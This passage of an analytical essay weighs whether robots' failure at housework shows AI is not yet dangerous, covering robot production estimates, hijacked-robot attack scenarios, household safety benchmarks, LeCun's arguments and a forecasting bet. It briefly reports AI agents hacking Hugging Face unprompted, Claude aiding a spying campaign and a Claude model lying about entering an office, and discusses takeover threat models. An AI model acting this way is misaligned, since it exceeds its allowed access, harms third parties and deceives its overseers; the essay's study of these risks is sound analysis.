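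If production is about 44,000 humanoids a year and doubles annually, it will reach 100 million a year after about 11 years. If it keeps quadrupling, as it nearly did in 2026, that will take between five and six years. Growth from such a small base usually slows, so the shorter estimate is probably too short unless something accelerates production.

Prices should fall as production grows. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from about $100,000 per humanoid at 10,000 robots a year and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy. After *n* doublings, the cost is

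$100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

Seven doublings would raise production to 1.28 million a year and cut the cost to about $21,000. Todd notes that the cost reduction per doubling ranges from 5% to 40% in other industries. At 5%, the same robot would still cost about $70,000, and at 40%, less than $3,000. The starting price is already out of date for small robots. Binder notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

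Estimates of the whole build-up differ widely:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lee | 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots |
| Binder | Tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI |
| Kokotajlo | About five times as fast as American industry's mobilisation in the Second World War |

*Once robots can do physical jobs* suggests that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years, an even higher figure than Binder's. Kokotajlo also expects companies to convert car factories, because cars and robots use similar parts. He thinks superintelligent systems would at first coach millions of unskilled workers through the construction by phone.

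Much of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. Lee describes an ordinary economy, with its regulations and cautious investors, while the others assume that AI can already do the cognitive work of engineers and managers. If it can, faster construction is plausible. But electricity supplies grow slowly even in Binder's model, which uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others. Generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

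*The AI industrial explosion, part 5* agrees that manufacturing would take only a few years once engineers knew what to build, but treats that knowledge as the main uncertainty. For example, a factory can't mass-produce a durable robot hand until somebody has designed one. This uncertainty is close to Lee's worry about tacit knowledge.

Binder also argues that production could grow rapidly even if a few tasks still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of labour. This is a good argument about economic growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could survive without people. If a single essential task still needs a person, even an economy that has grown twentyfold stops when nobody is left to do it. Rapid growth in robot production could therefore come well before self-sufficiency.

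### Harm by capable robots

Robots could also cause a catastrophe without replacing anyone, if somebody turned them into weapons. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that an enemy could take control of millions of robots with a single software update. They describe a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked robots, drones and vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while driverless cars and locomotives block the roads to emergency services and the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping.

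Few of the steps in this attack resemble housework. The trucks need to drive and the drones need to fly, and only loading the explosives requires hands. A criminal could already hijack a car to hurt its passengers, even if robots never got better at household tasks. The scale of the attack depends less on each robot's skill than on how many robots share the same security flaw.

Household ability matters more for harm inside buildings. Vermeer and colleagues consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones because a hacker can do more with them. A hijacked humanoid could attack someone in their home, whereas a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little. Better household scores could also increase the danger indirectly, since people buy more robots when the robots work, and each robot sold is another target for attackers.

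Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting this risk by giving robots only the abilities their job requires. A gardening robot doesn't need to be fast or strong enough to injure someone, and a robot without a powerful onboard computer is less useful as hardware for an AI to run on. They would ban weaponised, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian use. They also raise the possibility of banning fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials. They admit that such rules are hard to enforce and would sacrifice some of the economic benefit, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous.

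A hostile AI could take over more than robots. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI also controls drones and the water and power supplies. Household robots would help an attacker that can already shut off the water, but it could cause a catastrophe without them.

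*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* doesn't cover governments' own military robots, though they may be the larger risk. Binder argues that a country with an automated industrial base could build huge numbers of weapons without defence workers, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Rulers who no longer needed their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers would also have less reason to listen to them. This danger depends on robots being good at factory work and fighting, and it could arise even if the AI always obeyed orders.

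### Tests of whether robots avoid hazards

Two household safety benchmarks test whether a robot avoids hazards, not whether it has a dangerous capability. Both use simulated homes and give the AI ready-made actions, such as opening a cupboard, so neither measures dexterity.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) covers hazards that arise during ordinary chores. It adapts BEHAVIOR-1K tasks into 161 scenarios with 388 risks, for example by putting a bottle of oil on the stove. BEHAVIOR checks only the final state of the room, so a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and cleans the plate afterwards would pass. IS-Bench instead checks each safety condition when it matters. The plate has to be clean before the apple touches it, and the stove has to be off at some point after the robot uses it.

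With a general reminder to consider safety, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. When the researchers told it exactly which safety conditions to meet, it completed 67.5% safely. The model could mostly deal with the hazards but often failed to notice them. Asking it to identify the risks itself before planning left its safe success rate at 33.8% and lowered its overall success rate to 53.8%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

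*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests whether an AI refuses dangerous instructions. It includes 450 hazardous tasks, such as breaking a vase, and 300 harmless ones for comparison. The paper reports results for nine agents, which are software systems that use a language model to plan a robot's actions. With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious agent refused 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions, and six of the nine refused none.

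The results also show that a lack of ability can easily be mistaken for safety. An agent called CoELA refused none of the detailed hazardous instructions but achieved the harmful goal in only 16% of them, while another, Lota-Bench, achieved it in 60%. CoELA succeeded less often because it was less competent, not because it was more cautious. With a better planner and no other changes, it would probably do more harm.

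A robot that reliably refused dangerous instructions would be harder for its owner to misuse. It would offer much less protection against the hijackings that Vermeer and colleagues describe, because an attacker who can replace a robot's software can also remove its refusals.

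## Whether failure at housework shows that AI is not yet dangerous

Yann LeCun, who made the dishwasher argument, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. His argument is mainly about how machines learn, so better grippers would not answer it.

### The bar exam and the dishwasher

In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun notes that language models can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He says they also can't learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can. He concludes that they lack something basic, and says they can understand the physical world, remember things over time, reason and plan only in a primitive way, if at all.

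He blames the training data. A language model of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of words, which is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, but LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

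through the eyes alone, more than 50 times as much as the model. The writer who compiled the excerpts found another estimate of the nerve's capacity that is about a tenth of LeCun's, which would cut the ratio to about six. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive. The comparison of quantities is therefore shaky, but LeCun's other point doesn't depend on it. People rarely write down how a plate tips or a drawer sticks, so a model can't learn much about such things from text.

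LeCun says intelligence needs grounding in some reality so that a system can predict the results of its actions. He thinks that reality could be simulated and that a body isn't necessary. Planning depends on such predictions at several levels. To get from his New York office to Paris, for example, he has to reach the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means standing up and walking to the elevator. In 2024 he said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn those levels for itself.

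The strongest form of the argument is that anyone trying to take control of the world would constantly face new situations, with people working against them, and a system that needs hundreds of demonstrations to load a dishwasher is bad at learning from new situations. It passes exams because it has read so much, so its results exaggerate what it could do elsewhere. On this view, fear of such a system is premature until somebody finds a way to give AI the missing ability, and LeCun expected human-level AI to take at least a decade.

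Household results support what he says about learning. The BEHAVIOR policies often failed even with 200 demonstrations of each chore. In the simulated humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, the language models practised first but got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 scored episodes. Most of these models could play a full melody on a toy piano in most episodes, so they did learn something from practice, but they couldn't learn to handle a plate nearly as fast as a child does.

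Failure at housework is weak evidence that AI is not yet dangerous. Hacking, for example, mostly involves text and code, which make up most of what language models are trained on. LeCun's main arguments against extinction risk are that progress will be gradual, that AI won't want to dominate unless someone builds that desire in, and that people can use well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones. These claims could be true or false however well robots do housework.

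His argument about weapons is more relevant. He says that a team of 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions would still blow up a dozen rocket engines before one worked, and that biological weapons require the same kind of practical expertise. The laboratory trial with beginners gives this argument some support for models from mid-2025, but people rather than robots did the physical work in that trial.

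### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not become more worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about several recent incidents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun called such incidents entirely preventable and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said.

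He may be right about the cause. But even if the sandboxes leaked, the agents still found the leak and broke into another company's systems. They did this when language models controlling robots completed almost no household tasks.

At an event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover is science fiction. He also said that AI merely replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still thinks robots need a completely new kind of AI, one that can predict what will happen next and do things it hasn't been trained to do.

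Hacking and AI research, two of the main routes to catastrophe that don't require a body, are largely software work, where LeCun accepts that AI does more than replay old knowledge. His argument is still a good reason to doubt that today's AI has the full range of human abilities, but it is a much weaker reason to think that AI can't do serious damage with the abilities it has.

### The bet against short timelines

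In April 2022, the researchers Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet on a similar intuition in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They were responding to a post that gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen in time.

Five milestones concerned exams, mathematics, programming and the size of training runs. The other two were physical. One was a self-driving Tesla that rarely makes major mistakes. The other was a robot that could wash dishes, unload them from an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time.

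The detailed rules were stricter. Someone had to publish a credible video or report that gave the malfunction rate and showed how long the robot took with at least ten dishes. An error meant anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in ordinary use. The error rate had to be below 1% across full loading and unloading tests. The dishes had to start in natural positions, and the robot's movements could not be pre-programmed. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a robot would need about 300 consecutive tests without an error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

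Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the later bet to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it. As commenters pointed out, the bet therefore didn't contradict the post it responded to. The small number of takers doesn't prove much either, because money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout.

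Barnett said in the comments that he would be "genuinely baffled" if someone thought AGI could be imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars or dishwashing robots and AI was still poor at mathematics word problems. He thought AGI would then arrive almost out of nowhere.

One commenter replied that an AGI could rule every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes. Another reader asked how it could do that without physical capacity, and suggested that it might attack financial systems, computer networks and computer-operated weapons.

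The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, replied that an AI could become dangerous through extremely good, goal-directed software engineering, even if it understood the physical world hardly better than AI did in 2022. Driving and handling objects require excellent models of what a camera sees, and they involve control problems that seem unrelated to reasoning with symbols. The poster thought such an AI could probably do the mathematics problems too, if anyone bothered to train it for them.

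This reply has held up better than Barnett's remark. AI has since improved more at mathematics than at dishwashing, as the reply implied it could. But nobody has shown that software skill alone can lead to a takeover, so the most important part of the reply remains untested.

Few people in the discussion foresaw that AI would advance faster in mathematics than in housework. A commenter who worked with robots expected neither a dishwashing robot nor a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and was wrong about the medal. Another thought robotics would probably be solved suddenly and expected all seven milestones by 2024, but the dishwashing robot had not arrived by then.

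### Why they conceded, and where the milestones stand

Barnett's confidence began to fall within months. In June 2022, Google's language model Minerva scored just over 50% on MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett then looked through the problems and found that many were routine. He put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In his December 2022 post *Updating my AI timelines*, he said he had changed his views substantially.

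Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The model averaged about 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but the milestone required more than 80% in every subject, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had achieved that. It was not yet clear that any two milestones had been reached, but he expected to lose because of progress on exams and mathematics and the rising cost of training runs. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and robots played no part in either decision.

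| Milestone | Barnett's later comment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Guessing alone scores 25% | Easily met on average, but harder to confirm for every subject |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in time | Unclear, because companies rarely publish costs |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met in 2024 |
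| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Wrong programs could pass the tests | Probably met, but developers rarely report this test now |
| Olympiad gold medal | Easier than an expert had suggested | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | "fundamentally right about this one" | Not met |
| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles in a self-driving Tesla | 100,000 miles is not very far | Not shown |

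The MATH and Olympiad milestones would have been enough to lose the 2026 bet. The Tesla milestone is hard to settle because it includes mistakes that a human driver prevents and requires a report from Tesla itself. A commenter had suggested allowing any company's cars, which would have made that milestone easier to meet.

Robots have to be fast as well as reliable to pass the dishes test. Most of the robots that Epoch AI's reviewers examined took at least twice as long as people, but the bet allowed only 20% more time than a person takes. A robot could be too slow to pass this test and still be useful in most homes.

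Barnett's concession also didn't mean he expected the world to change soon. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks partly because people with different views of AI could agree on them. In a later comment, Barnett said his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation or war could cause long delays even if the software was very impressive. Unlike LeCun, he could therefore become more worried about danger even if robots got no better at housework.

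### Housework beside mathematics, hacking and AI research

The gap between the milestones has since widened. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

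Thirteen days after the announcement, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet managed. The contrast with the announcement is real, although "finally" is a little late, because DYNA Robotics' machine had already folded 200,000 towels for businesses.

These are some of the main results since the spring of 2025:

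| Date | Housework | Mathematics, hacking and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | π0.5 tidies unfamiliar homes, with mistakes | AlphaEvolve cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| July 2025 | | AI systems reach gold-medal scores at the Olympiad; AI tools slow experienced programmers by 19% |
| Autumn 2025 | | Claude does most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations |
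| End of 2025 | BEHAVIOR winner completes 12.4% of trials | |
| July 2026 | Language models complete at most 5.5% of simulated tabletop trials | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | A humanoid nearly gets full marks on a household course | |
| September 2026 | Helix 2.5 completes 56% of trials in rented homes | OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
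| November 2026 | Language models rack five dishes in 90 simulated episodes | Claude and Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The August result comes from the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (张, 2026), which reads like an advertisement for the Chinese company Galbot, reports that the company's robot beat 15 other teams on a household course lasting about half an hour. The robot put away clutter, took a wallet to the right place, did laundry and folded trousers. Partway through, it had to collect a parcel from the door and then resume its earlier task, an interruption that a fixed sequence of movements can't handle.

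The article also mentions that most teams in the service events chose remote control, even though the rules halved their scores for using it. A team that wanted the highest average score would choose remote control only if it expected its robot to earn less than half as much on its own as it would under remote control before the penalty. Two months later, people were also controlling the robots of Tau, a home-cleaning service described in MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). Tau keeps its prices low because it wants recordings from customers' homes to train future models.

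Household robots and AI in other fields have both improved quickly, partly for the same reasons. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.5 at controlling simulated robot arms, and coding agents have begun to write robot software, so progress in AI research now contributes to robotics. But their levels of ability are very different. The leading models still couldn't wash dishes when one of them helped solve a problem that had been open since 1859.

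This is enough to refute the strict claim that an AI must master housework before it can do anything alarming. It doesn't show how closely skill at housework is linked to dangerous capability, because there is no common scale for comparing a proof with a folded towel. The gap between AI's mathematics and its housework can also look larger than it is, because journalists report the most impressive mathematics, whereas a household benchmark gives a robot's average success rate.

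Part of the gap comes from how easily people can check the work. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep one correct proof, while a robot that drops one plate in ten is useless however good the other nine look. In the 2024 interview, LeCun argued that errors build up in text, much as they do over a long chore, because each word has some chance of taking the model off course. He admitted that treating these errors as independent is a very strong assumption. If every line of the Riemann proof had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error, the chance of getting all 17 million right would have been

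0.999999¹⁷ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. The proof exists because Lean can point out errors and an AI can correct them.

Hacking is like proving a theorem in that many attempts can fail as long as one succeeds. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per target who tries 30 independent targets has a 79% chance of getting into at least one. The same 5% would be a terrible score for a household robot. Average reliability in a kitchen can therefore make AI look further from a successful cyberattack than it is. A biological attack allows fewer easy retries, so housework is a fairer comparison there, at least for the practical steps.

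AI research falls somewhere in between. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's errors, but some experiments take weeks and cost millions of dollars. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at improving AI. He says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

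Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, replies that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and doesn't mean AGI has arrived. This is a fair objection to treating one proof as evidence of complete human-level ability, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a skilled hacker or weapons researcher could guide an AI too. Yudkowsky's inference also goes further than the evidence, since nobody yet knows how well the methods transfer to AI research. A single achievement in mathematics is better evidence about ability in neighbouring fields than failure at washing dishes is, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

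Household robots have been late for decades, but someone who concluded from this that AI always arrives late would have been badly wrong about mathematics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Yudkowsky notes that a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

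The same researchers also found that five Claude models were almost always helpful, honest and harmless when answering written questions about everyday situations, but much less so when controlling a simulated robot in them. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. Like the test with the toddler and the knife, this one was designed to provoke failures. The results still suggest that neither skill nor good conduct with a robot can be inferred directly from a model's performance in text, or the other way round.

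### How far failure should move an estimate

How much failure at housework should change our estimate of the danger depends on the threat. "Failure" means that no robot can reliably do ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes. Each threat is a claim about AI that exists today, including unreleased systems. The likelihood ratio of a failure is *a* ÷ *b*, where *a* is the probability of failure if the threat is real and *b* is the probability of failure if it isn't. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

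Take first an AI that could cause a catastrophe without a body. Suppose someone puts its probability at 20%. Robots could easily still be clumsy if it existed, so let *a* be 0.80, and let *b* be 0.95. The odds then fall from 0.25 to

0.25 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.21

which is a probability of about 17%. Failure at housework is slightly reassuring, but it removes less than three percentage points.

Self-sufficient AI is different. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would probably be able to do the dishes, so let *a* be only 0.05 and *b* be 0.90. Starting from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds fall to

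(1 ÷ 9) × (0.05 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.006

which is a probability of about 0.6%. Here the same failure is strong evidence. It applies to the present, though. A person who accepts the 0.6% could still think that self-sufficient AI is likely within ten years, as Cotra does.

The disagreement with LeCun is largely about *a* in the first calculation, the probability that robots would fail at housework in a world with dangerous AI. If he is right that a dangerous AI would need the same understanding of the world that lets a child load a dishwasher, *a* should be much lower. With *a* at 0.40 instead of 0.80, the estimate would fall from 20% to 9.5%. The hacking incidents support a high *a* for cyberattack, because agents broke into real systems while robots were still failing. A lower *a* is easier to defend for an AI that would have to outmanoeuvre governments for years.

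The second calculation also has a weak point, because self-sufficient AI might rely on excavators and factory arms and never become good at housework. If that raises *a* from 0.05 to 0.30, the estimate falls less, from 10% to 3.6%. This is still a large drop, so the conclusion holds despite a fairly big change in the assumption.

Repeating the update for every disappointing robot would be a mistake. Ten failures with a common cause, such as grippers without a sense of touch, are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so they don't justify ten updates of the first kind, which would take the estimate from 20% to about 4%. Most people who estimate the risk also already know that robots are bad at housework. If their 20% takes this into account, another failed dishwasher test should barely change it.

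### What a sudden success would mean

The same assumptions determine what to make of a success. If failure has a probability of 0.80 when the bodiless threat is real and 0.95 when it isn't, success has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. For self-sufficient AI, they are 0.95 and 0.10. The estimates then change as follows:

| Illustrative threat today | Before the result | After failure | After success |
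|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without a body | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| Self-sufficient AI | 10% | 0.6% | 51% |

Success would move the first estimate of 20% much further than failure would, because the chance of success is only 8%. The average of the estimates after success and after failure, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 20%.

The jump to 50% depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, however. A company could make a reliable household robot by collecting enormous numbers of recordings, without any advance in general ability. If the probability of such a success without the threat were 0.15, the estimate would rise only from 20% to 25%, because success would be barely more probable with the threat than without it.

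LeCun's own standard would be more informative. If a general model watched one demonstration in a stranger's kitchen and then reliably loaded the dishwasher there, its success would be hard to attribute to training on a large collection of dishwashing videos. If the chance of this success was 20% with the bodiless threat and 2% without it, the estimate would rise to 71%. Someone who finds the dishwasher argument convincing today should be prepared to shift their estimate by about that much if a model succeeds.

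The 51% estimate for self-sufficient AI is probably too high after the progress of 2026. Ordinary improvement could soon make household robots reliable, and a robot that can tidy a bedroom is still far from one that can repair a chip plant. The more people expect robots to manage housework without self-sufficient AI, the less that success should alarm them. If success had a 40% chance without self-sufficient AI, instead of 10%, seeing it would raise the estimate from 10% to about 21%.
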